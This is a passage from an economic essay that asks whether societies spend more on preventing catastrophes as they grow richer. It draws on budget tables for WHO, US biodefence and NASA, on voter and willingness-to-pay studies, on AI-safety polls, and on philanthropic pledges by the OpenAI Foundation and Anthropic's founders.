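| US grants for hospital preparedness | $515 million (2003) | $305 million (2024) | $45 | $10 |
| WHO's base budget, yearly average | $1.7 billion (2018–19) | $2.1 billion (2026–27) | $20 | $17 |
| NASA's planetary defence | $4 million (2009) | $251 million (2024 request) | $0.30 | $9 |
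| US Cooperative Threat Reduction | $400 million (1992) | $351 million (2024) | $61 | $12 |
| US nuclear forces, yearly average | $36 billion (2014–23) | $95 billion (2025–34) | $1,700 | $2,600 |

Four of the six shares fell, and one of the two that rose pays for weapons. But the results depend heavily on the starting year. The figures for both American health programmes start just after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. In 1999 the federal government had given states only about $40 million to prepare for such an attack, or about $4 per million dollars of GDP. That share rose twentyfold in three years, then fell by more than two-thirds over the next two decades. Preparedness therefore looks like an extreme luxury if the figures start in 1999, but if they start in 2002, Americans spent less on it, even in dollars, as they got richer.

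The U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction program pays to secure and destroy dangerous weapons abroad. Congress created it in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and it was unclear who would guard its warheads. After inflation, the program's 2024 budget was less than half the size of its first, and much of it now goes to reducing biological threats. The Energy Department spends about $2.5 billion more a year on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Even including that money, the United States plans to spend more than $30 on its own nuclear forces for every dollar it spends on reducing these threats, as the argument about rivalry would suggest.

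Spending is a poor measure of nuclear safety, though, because a government can become safer by owning fewer warheads, even as its safety budget shrinks. The American stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 3,700 in 2023, and a smaller stockpile costs less to maintain.

NASA's planetary defence programme, which looks for asteroids that might hit the Earth, fits the luxury argument best. Its budget grew about sixtyfold while the American economy doubled. But Congress had ordered NASA in 2005 to find most of the larger asteroids. In 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, and the next year the budget doubled to $40 million. One space telescope accounts for about $210 million of the 2024 request, so the programme's share of the economy could fall again after the telescope is launched.

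If wealth raises spending on preventing any catastrophe, it should do so first for asteroid defence, because one rich country can do the work alone and no rival has a reason to object. But this means spending grew fastest on one of the smallest dangers. Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet ends humanity within a century at about one in a million, against 3 per cent for engineered pandemics.

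National income affects each country's share of WHO's membership dues but not the total, which members set by vote. As China's capacity to pay grew, its share rose from under 2 per cent in the early 2000s to about 20 per cent. Members left the total nearly flat for years, and in 2020–21 dues covered only 16 per cent of the approved budget, according to WHO (2025). Voluntary donations paid for most of the rest.

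Other programmes have no consistent spending figures over time. The Pandemic Fund gives countries grants for surveillance, laboratories and health workers, and its board describes it as the only global fund with pandemic preparedness as its primary mandate. It dates only from 2022, so its earlier share is zero and a growth rate would be meaningless. WHO's base budget covers everything from tobacco to maternal health. Health Policy Watch reports a base budget of $918.5 million for WHO's emergencies programme in 2026–27, but earlier figures for emergencies are not comparable because WHO regrouped its budget in 2020. Totals for American biodefence depend on whether the analyst includes items such as ordinary vaccine research or hospital equipment.

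An organisation's budget can also appear to grow or shrink depending on which totals people compare. The WHO's budget fell by about 15 per cent between 2024–25 and 2026–27 on a like-for-like basis. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* gives figures of $6.8 billion and $4.2 billion, a fall of 38 per cent, but only the first includes polio eradication and emergency appeals.

The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, has a support unit that began in 2007 with three staff. Members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. Ord put the convention's yearly budget at $1.4 million, or less than two cents per million dollars of world GDP. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has around 500 staff. Nearly the same countries belong to both treaties, so what governments agreed to do explains the size of these budgets much better than what they could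 afford. The chemical treaty provides for inspections, while talks on a similar system for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

### Money after Covid

Public-health officials describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and then lose interest. By that pattern, Covid-19 should have led to heavy spending. WHO links it to more than 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 and to losses above $10 trillion, according to Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness*. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, or nearly $700 a year per million dollars of GDP. Congress did not approve the plan, although such spending passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on Shulman and Thornley's figures.

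International budgets did rise. According to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO’s 2026-2027 budget proposal*, WHO's base budget reached $4.97 billion for 2024–25, nearly 50 per cent more than in 2018–19. World GDP grew by about 30 per cent over the same period, so WHO's budget also rose as a share of world GDP. WHO expected this to continue, and under a draft budget from September 2024, its regional office for the Americas, PAHO, would receive 18 per cent more (PAHO, 2024).

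In January 2025 the United States, WHO's largest donor, announced that it would leave. WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and cut nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026 (Sassmannshausen 2026, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*). The contingency fund that pays for the first response to an outbreak held less than $20 million in May 2026, against a target of $100 million, or just over a cent per person worldwide. Financial support for the fund fell by more than 30 per cent in 2025, according to Think Global Health.

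Falling incomes can't explain the American decision. Income per head in the United States was roughly a tenth higher in 2025 than in 2019, so with an income elasticity of 2, spending should have risen by about a fifth. The government also cut preparedness at home. In August 2025 it wound down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., doubted that the vaccines worked well against respiratory viruses, and a higher national income gives a government no reason to buy vaccines it expects to fail.

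Recessions can have the same effect. During the downturn that began in 2008, WHO reduced its emergency teams. According to Health Policy Watch, WHO's independent oversight committee said this had serious consequences for the organization when Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. WHO cut its emergency capacity again while its largest donor was getting richer. If budgets fall in bad times and don't reliably recover in good ones, their share of income can decline over several decades of growth.

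Other countries responded to the American withdrawal by contributing more. Members raised their dues by 20 per cent in 2025, for the second time in two years. China promised $50 million a year, less than a tenth of what the United States had been giving. Health Policy Watch counted 42 other first-time voluntary donors, 35 of them low- or middle-income countries. The shortfall in the base budget shrank from $1.5 billion in May 2025 to $420 million a year later.

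These new donors give the luxury argument some support. As Sassmannshausen notes, WHO's voluntary donors have generally been the richest economies, and many middle-income countries could now afford to join them. If they do, total spending could rise with world income even if the United States pays nothing. So far, though, countries have been slow to pay even their compulsory dues. WHO collects about 70 per cent of these dues, and $184 million for 2025 was still unpaid in May 2026.

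World leaders met at the United Nations on 25 September 2026 and renewed their pledges on pandemics, as they had in 2023. The July draft declaration (United Nations, 2026) welcomed progress since 2023 but acknowledged that the world is "still insufficiently prepared". Negotiators have not finished the part of WHO's 2025 pandemic agreement on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines based on them. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, expects to consider that part in May 2027.

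Spending may also have grown more slowly than the danger. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) argues that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging, and that a decade of investment has not made the world safer from pandemics. This is a judgement, since nobody can measure the hazard rate for pandemics directly, but if it is right, societies have spent more on safety and still face more danger.

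Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, reports that speakers at the World Health Summit in October asked governments to treat pandemic preparedness as national security instead of optional health spending. Drug companies, whose executives were among the speakers, would gain from larger orders. The change might help preserve funding, because governments tend to protect defence budgets when money is short. It could also worry rival countries, which can't easily tell whether a laboratory studies dangerous germs for defence or attack.

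### Votes for relief and none for preparation

Voters' behavior might explain why budgets rise after a disaster and then fall. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal spending on natural disasters in more than 3,000 counties with the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so that lasting differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes, would not distort the results.

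Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, which works out to about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences, had no significant effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total.

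The standard error of the $15 estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the best project still waiting for money would probably save less. Even a saving of $3 would make preparation a good investment.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Voters did not reward preparation projects more when they started and finished within one president's term, so confusion about whom to credit probably wasn't the main cause. Nor did they reward large projects more than small ones. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it paid for clearing debris or repairing public property. Voters seem to have responded to money for themselves and their neighbours, which would weaken politicians' incentive to fund protection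 that benefits everyone equally.

Their figures also allow a small test of the luxury argument. Federal spending on preparation, excluding grants to fire departments, was $1.41 per person in the three years before the 1988 election and $1.59 in the three years before the 2000 election. Real income per head rose by more than a quarter in between, which implies an income elasticity of about 0.5. By 2004 spending had fallen to $0.53 per person, as the government turned its attention to terrorism. Including new grants to fire departments raises the 2004 figure to $3.55. Compared with 1988, spending on preparation therefore either fell by about three-fifths or rose to two and a half times its earlier level, depending on whether those grants are counted.

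Relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 per person over the same 16 years, and from 11 to 59 cents for each dollar of damage, while real income per person rose by about a third. Of the spending in this record, compensation after a disaster looks most like a luxury. People might reasonably want more insurance as they get richer, but nobody can compensate the dead, and after an extinction nobody would be left to receive or pay for relief.

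Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters don't want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent would put relief first. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The respondents then judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support from spending on prevention as from spending on relief.

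Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures that dealt only with disaster prevention to voters at general elections. Of these, 82 per cent passed, compared with 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections. With 11 measures, that is a difference of less than one measure. The votes do show that people will approve spending on prevention when asked directly.

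The two studies can both be right. In the survey, respondents knew what each governor had done, but in a real election few voters know that a levee exists until it fails. Presidents also get news coverage for bringing relief money to a flooded town, but not for preventing a flood. Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage, so they could not test this explanation. Gilens and his co-authors also cite earlier work which found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

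If so, many voters already want more prevention at today's incomes, and governments don't provide it. If those voters were richer, they still wouldn't see the floods that prevention had averted. Support for prevention also depends on more than income. When Gilens and his co-authors repeated their questions in 2023, support for more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points and support for more relief by 3.0, although a majority still preferred prevention. Americans had not become poorer, but their memories of Covid had begun to fade.

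### Preparedness scores and Covid deaths

Preparedness scores are meant to capture what governments get for their spending. The Global Health Security Index, which two American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, rated 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The average score was 40 out of 100 overall and 52 among high-income countries. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by Britain. On this measure, richer countries had bought more protection on average, though they still scored far below 100.

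Covid arrived within months. WHO estimates that in 2020 and 2021 the United States had about 140 more deaths a year per 100,000 people than normal, while Japan, which scored 60 on the index, and New Zealand, which scored 54, had slightly fewer than normal. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found that the index and two similar measures had no meaningful link with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. They also found that countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections.

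A later study by Ledesma and colleagues (2023), several of whom had helped produce the index, found more support for it. The study corrected for poor countries missing many Covid deaths in their records and for rich countries having more old people, who are far more likely to die of the disease. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality on average, although the United States still did much worse than its score suggested.

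Neither study isolates the effect of preparation, because a country with a high score usually also has a high income, good hospitals and people who can work from home. The correction for age also shows that comparisons between rich and poor countries can mislead in both directions. Wealth helps people live long enough to become vulnerable to a new virus, so a rich country may need more protection than a poor one to have the same number of deaths.

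The American result suggests that a country can have the tools of protection without using them well. The United States had excellent laboratories and a national stockpile, but its first official test for the virus was faulty, and state governments disagreed about masks and closures. The index itself ranked the country 175th for access to health care. Trust may be even harder to increase through spending. About three-quarters of Americans trusted their federal government most of the time in 1958, but only about a fifth have done so in recent years, even though income per head more than tripled over that period. If the Lancet study's finding about trust is correct, the United States became less able to use its protection even as it grew richer.

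### Costs that budgets leave out

Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, little more than a dollar per million dollars of world GDP. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that this figure leaves out regulation and programmes with mixed motives. They also claim that the share of potential consumption people give up for existential safety has only risen as technology has advanced, because it started at zero. They cite the historian Thomas Moynihan, who argues that hardly anyone 300 years ago imagined that humanity could destroy itself.

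Government spending on preventing catastrophes has probably risen over the past three centuries as countries grew richer, but that doesn't show that income was the cause. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses did not exist 300 years ago, and neither did the science needed to understand them. Budgets since 1990 are a better test of whether wealth raises spending, because the main dangers were already known, and they show no steady rise.

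The objection about hidden costs is stronger. When a government forbids an experiment, its budget hardly changes, but society loses whatever the experiment would have produced. In 2014 the United States began a three-year pause in funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. Climate policy is a much larger example. Lashkari's lower figure for American spending on climate mitigation and prevention is 0.6 per cent of GDP, or $6,000 per million dollars, which is more than twice the planned cost of the nuclear forces. Most of that money protects people from harms well short of extinction, but it also lowers the chance of extreme warming.

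The hidden costs would have to be enormous, however, to justify present policy. Jones's rough minimum for spending on the risk from AI, 1.8 per cent of GDP, is about 15,000 times Ord's figure as a share of income. Budgets can also overstate protection. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from an American army laboratory that worked on biodefence, and that one of the laboratory's scientists had posted them. After the attacks, the government paid for many more laboratories to handle such germs.

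Hidden costs change the trend only if they grow faster than the budget. If society always gives up $100 in forgone activity for every dollar in the budget, the total share falls whenever the budget's share falls. Nobody has added up these costs over time, and they sometimes move in the opposite direction from the budget. In May 2025, while it was withdrawing from WHO, the American government ordered a new halt to federal funding for the most dangerous virus experiments. President Trump justified the order partly by the possibility that Covid had escaped from a laboratory. The order's supporters considered this research a threat to millions of people, and restricting it took almost no new money.

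## Surveys and experiments on paying to prevent catastrophes

A government may spend less on prevention than its citizens would like, so budgets are weak evidence of what individuals want. The growth models assume that individuals will pay more for safety as they get richer and as the danger grows. Researchers have tested both assumptions by asking people what they would pay, and others have studied people who suddenly came into money.

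### A monthly tax for an early-warning system

*Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases* (Himmler, van Exel and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 3,140 people aged 18 to 65 in six European countries, conducted in early 2018, two years before Covid-19. The survey described an international system that would detect and contain outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola, SARS and bird flu. Every adult would have to help fund it through a monthly tax, so nobody could leave the cost to others. Respondents marked the amounts they would definitely pay and those they would definitely not pay, then named a figure in between. The median was €10 a month per household and the mean was €21.80.

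Richer households offered more money but a smaller share of their income. A household with twice another's income offered about €7 more a month, roughly a third of the average offer, which implies an income elasticity of about 0.46. The last column of the table gives the elasticity calculated the same way within each country.

| Country | Average monthly household income | Average monthly offer | Offer as a share of income | Income elasticity within the country |
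|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | €6,417 | €28.33 | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | €3,339 | €20.74 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| Germany | €3,076 | €21.01 | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Netherlands | €2,715 | €22.71 | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Italy | €2,495 | €27.32 | 1.1% | 0.4 |
| Hungary | €1,214 | €8.89 | 0.7% | 0.6 |

At an elasticity of 0.46, a tenfold rise in income would multiply the typical offer by 2.9 and cut its share of income by about 70 per cent. On this evidence, protection against epidemics is a necessity in every country in the survey.

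The elasticity of 0.46 may be too low. Respondents chose from a printed list of amounts and may have taken it as a hint about what a normal contribution would be, which would narrow the gap between what rich and poor people offered. Rich respondents may also have named a tax they thought their neighbours could afford. Himmler and colleagues dropped offers above 5 per cent of income, which probably raised the estimate, because poor households reach that limit sooner. They also dropped people who offered nothing because they thought the government should pay, which lowered the estimate, because these people had lower incomes. For protection to be a luxury, the true elasticity would still have to be more than twice the estimate.

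Such surveys are often criticized because people say they would pay more than they really would. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical with real payments across 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35, though in some studies it was far higher. Exaggeration changes the estimated elasticity only if rich and poor people exaggerate by different proportions, but it inflates the total. Himmler and colleagues calculate that the median offers would raise about €6.5 billion a year in the six countries if half of the households paid. Even if people paid only a third of what they said, the six countries would raise about as much as WHO's entire base budget. That suggests many Europeans wanted more protection than they were getting, even at their existing incomes.

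Researchers repeated the survey in 2020, and offers rose in every country except Hungary, according to *Did the COVID-19 pandemic change the willingness to pay*. The implied British total rose from €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion a year, although the British economy shrank by about a tenth in 2020. At an elasticity of 0.46, incomes would have to more than double to produce that increase. Fear had a similar effect in Germany. *Willingness to bear economic costs of measures against SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* found that most respondents would give up some income to pay for measures against the virus, and that those who saw the infection as more dangerous were more willing.

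### Insensitivity to scale

The 2018 survey also varied what the warning system would achieve. In the basic version, it cut a person's risk of a year in poor health from 4 to 2 per cent. In the catastrophic version, it cut the risk of immediate death from 60 to 20 per cent. Perry-Duxbury, Himmler and colleagues (2022), in *Willingness to pay for health gains*, report that the median offer rose from €8.50 a month to €13.17. By their measure of health, the catastrophic version offered about 1,700 times as much benefit, but the average offer was 1.4 times as high. They found that a cut in risk 20 times larger, on its own, raised offers by 15 per cent, although their regression coefficient implies 22 per cent.

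Surveys sometimes find that people would pay about the same to prevent a large harm as a small one, which economists call insensitivity to scale. In the best-known example, from 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture one oil-soaked bird and choose an amount based on how the picture makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect.

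Some flattening makes sense, because nobody could have paid 1,700 times the basic offer. But respondents offered far less than they could afford, on average less than 1 per cent of household income to cut their risk of death by 40 percentage points. By contrast, the imaginary planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would give up at least 70 per cent of yearly consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction.

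The VSL only makes sense if payments are roughly proportional to the risk removed. If people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and the same $100 to avoid a chance twice as large, their VSL drops from $10 million to $5 million, and a researcher can get almost any figure by changing the size of the risk reduction in the question. The European respondents offered about €18 a month on average to cut the risk of death from 4 to 2 per cent. If a year of payments buys that protection, the implied VSL is about €11,000, far below the $8.4 million the OECD recommends for the European Union.

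Europeans value their lives more than that. Many respondents were probably expressing support for a good cause, as they might by donating to a charity. The elasticity of 0.46 would then measure how much more people give to good causes when they are richer, which may be a poor guide to how much more they would pay to stay alive.

People could also really be this insensitive to the size of shared dangers. In the Kuznets models, the planner turns to safety because the danger and the value of life both keep rising. If voters responded to danger as the survey respondents did, a tenfold increase in the hazard rate would raise their willingness to pay by only 11 to 17 per cent. Nearly all the increase in willingness to pay would have to come from rising income, and with an income elasticity below 1, rising income alone would not keep safety's share of the budget constant.

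Richard Carson, who has defended such surveys, points out that most well-designed ones find that people will pay more for a larger benefit. The European survey found this too, but proportionality is a much harder test. Every respondent in the European survey also answered the basic question first, which may have influenced their later answers. That can't explain the bird study's result, because each group in that study saw only one number.

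### Games with real losses

Experiments with real money avoid empty promises, but their stakes are very small. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent chance of "extinction", which wiped out their winnings and ended their chance to earn more. Every £0.02 they invested halved the risk in that round. Players spent too much against the small risks and too little against the large ones, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. This resembles insensitivity to scale, even though participants had real money at stake and plenty of practice. It also suggests that people don't neglect every danger, since participants overspent on the smallest risks.

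In another experiment, reported in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, 2,072 participants divided a fixed budget among several existential risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of surviving one danger and a 90 per cent chance of surviving another, and the budget can add 10 percentage points to either. Spending everything on the worse danger gives a 54 per cent chance of surviving both, while an even split gives 52 per cent. Participants properly accounted for how effective money was against each risk, but allocated it too conservatively. If officials behave the same way, a richer society would lose part of the benefit of its larger budget.

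### How bad people think extinction is

Ordinary people care about human extinction. In the first study of *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78 per cent of 183 Americans called it bad. They also compared funding work to prevent extinction with funding other areas of government, such as education and health care. Their average answer was 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important and 7 meant that preventing extinction was much more important. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, also found that people consider prevention a priority for society and want far more done about it. Neither result measures how much people would pay to prevent extinction.

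Schubert and colleagues then asked people to imagine three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who invented the thought experiment, believed the step from 80 to 100 per cent was a larger loss than the step from zero to 80, because extinction also destroys humanity's future. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

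| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile but don't die | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

Most people given the basic version seem to judge a catastrophe by the number of deaths, as in VSL calculations. By that measure, the first 80 per cent of deaths is four times as bad as the last 20 per cent. Their answers therefore fit models in which people protect only themselves, but give little support to models in which the public also pays to protect distant generations.

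The last row suggests how AI could increase concern about extinction without raising anybody's income. If people saw convincing signs that a wonderful future was possible, more of them might think extinction uniquely bad. That would be a change in beliefs, though it might well accompany rapid growth.

### Lottery winners

Comparing rich and poor respondents can mislead, because they also differ in education, age and upbringing. A lottery comes closest to testing the effect of wealth with preferences held fixed, because it makes some people richer at random.

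In a 2016 study, David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Björn Wallace used official registers to follow Swedish lottery players. Larger prizes had no detectable effect on how long adults lived or how much health care they used, except perhaps for slightly fewer prescriptions for mental-health drugs. The researchers could rule out an effect on ten-year mortality even a sixth as large as the gap between richer and poorer Swedes would suggest. Sweden's public health system may leave winners with little extra care to buy, but they could still have bought safety in other ways.

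Bénédicte Apouey and Andrew Clark found in 2015 that British lottery winners had better mental health but smoked more and drank more socially, while their general health stayed the same. Dutch winners in a study by Peter Kuhn and colleagues spent much of their money on cars and other durable goods. New cars are usually safer than old ones, but few people buy them mainly for safety.

An American experiment gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group $50 a month. Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments raised medical spending by about $20 a month, roughly 2 per cent of the extra money. American households on average devote about 8 per cent of their spending to health care. The experiment suggests that the income elasticity of health spending is well below 1, although public insurance covers many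 poor Americans and the payments were too brief to change how people planned their lives.

Sudden wealth doesn't seem to make people more supportive of public spending either. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) surveyed 342 American lottery winners. Winners of larger prizes were more hostile to estate taxes and perhaps to redistribution than winners of smaller ones, but their broader views on what government should provide hardly differed. In Britain, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald (2014) found that winners shifted towards the political right, more so after larger wins.

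None of these studies asked about pandemics or nuclear war. The sums were also small next to the growth some economists expect from AI. A $1 million prize spread over 40 years adds $25,000 a year. A lottery winner also gets richer while everyone else's wealth stays the same, which gives her a new reason to resist taxes on the rich. That reason would disappear if AI enriched everyone equally, but if AI mainly enriched the owners of capital, they would be in much the same position as the lottery winners.

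### Slower AI in exchange for safety

Americans regularly tell pollsters that they would accept slower AI progress for the sake of safety. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 per cent preferred speed. Yet 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that registered voters favoured such rules even when the question mentioned that the United States might lose its lead.

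Groups that campaign on AI risk get similar answers when they ask about stricter measures. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it.

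Answers depend heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Results also vary when polls simply ask whether AI is advancing too fast. In a YouGov poll, 71 per cent of Americans said AI was progressing too quickly (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*), while 57 per cent said it was moving too fast in a larger survey by Blue Rose Research (2026).

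These polls also don't mention what slower AI would cost. In the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds 8.3 per cent to American GDP by 2030, which is about $7,000 per person a year at today's output. A respondent who accepts slower AI might hesitate if the question mentioned that sum.

If safety from AI were a luxury, richer people should be the most willing to give up speed in AI development. Gallup reports majorities for safety rules in all its main subgroups, and the AI Policy Institute breaks its results down by party, age and gender, but neither gives a split by income. Other surveys do, though on different questions, and in them richer Americans seem more comfortable with AI. In a 2019 survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, 59 per cent of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33 per cent of those below $30,000.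 In a 2026 poll covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 47 per cent of higher-income respondents worried about losing jobs to AI, against 56 per cent of those earning under $50,000. Richer people may be more comfortable because they expect to gain more from AI, or because they have had more education. GovAI found a slightly larger gap in support between college graduates and people who had not gone beyond high school.

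## What the money from the AI boom has paid for so far

Polls ask people about slowing AI without requiring them to give anything up. The AI boom has already made a few people and organisations very rich, and how they have used the money is stronger evidence, though there is little of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each promised part of their value to good causes. In 2026 both companies also held back some of their work because it had become dangerous, a small version of the sacrifice the planner makes in the Kuznets models.

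### What OpenAI's nonprofit has given

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company. An agreement with regulators in October 2025 left the foundation with a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. Until then it had given away very little. According to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the foundation's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business, and in 2024 it gave $7.6 million in grants. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) mentions two safety grants within that total: $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very advanced AI.

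The Foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for work on the risks of AI, but set no deadline for spending it. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, which is less than 1 per cent of its stake in OpenAI. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion, though the rule may not cover this foundation.

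Most of the $1 billion will not go to preventing catastrophes, because it also has to cover medical research, help for workers and grants to community groups. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models, but also research on how AI affects young people. In June, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants.

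The money has paid for a $17.2 million biosecurity grant to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens by reading all the genetic material in a sample. The grant is meant to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three. The method can detect an engineered virus even if it isn't on any list of known threats. If infections double every three days, an outbreak caught 11 days sooner will have infected about a thirteenth as many people.

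The Foundation's other gifts are similar in size. It gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits in October 2026, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), and joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million partnership to improve city services. In April it announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's.

If safety were a luxury for this donor, its share of the Foundation's giving should have risen as the Foundation got richer. In 2024 safety received about 26 per cent of the total, though through only two grants. The $130 million for resilience is 13 per cent of the $1 billion planned for the year, but 46 per cent of the $280 million announced for diseases, resilience and community groups. The share has therefore either halved or nearly doubled, depending on which total is used.

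### Anthropic's founders and staff

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares, and in October it added the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it describes in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

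The fund's rule almost fits the definition of a luxury good, because its holding can grow faster than the company's value. Subject to stockholders' approval, the fund starts with 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, bringing the fund's share to as much as 15 per cent. Its holding would then be worth 30 times as much as at the start, an elasticity of about 1.5.

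But the board can decline to add the shares, and the rule does not direct any money to safety. Anthropic describes only one problem in detail, the effect of AI on jobs, for which it had already committed $200 million. As of October, Anthropic had not published the baseline or said how the fund would make decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*.

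The same report puts these commitments at a total of roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares, which would be worth $300 billion at the offer price. TechCrunch's estimate is about $156 billion, as quoted in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The two figures evidently rest on different assumptions, and both depend on the share price. Within a week of the sale, the shares had fallen below the offer price, and Dagens PS put the company's value at just over $1 trillion. At that value, the founders' pledge would be worth about a third less than at the offer price.

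The table separates promises from payments.

| Commitment | Size | Status | For preventing catastrophes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's pledge | $25 billion | no deadline | in part |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | over $130 million | close to final in June 2026 | in part |
| Grant to SecureBio | $17.2 million | awarded | yes |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | voluntary, and the founders can revoke it | for the founders to decide |
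| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the offer price | needed stockholders' approval when announced | undecided; jobs are the main example |

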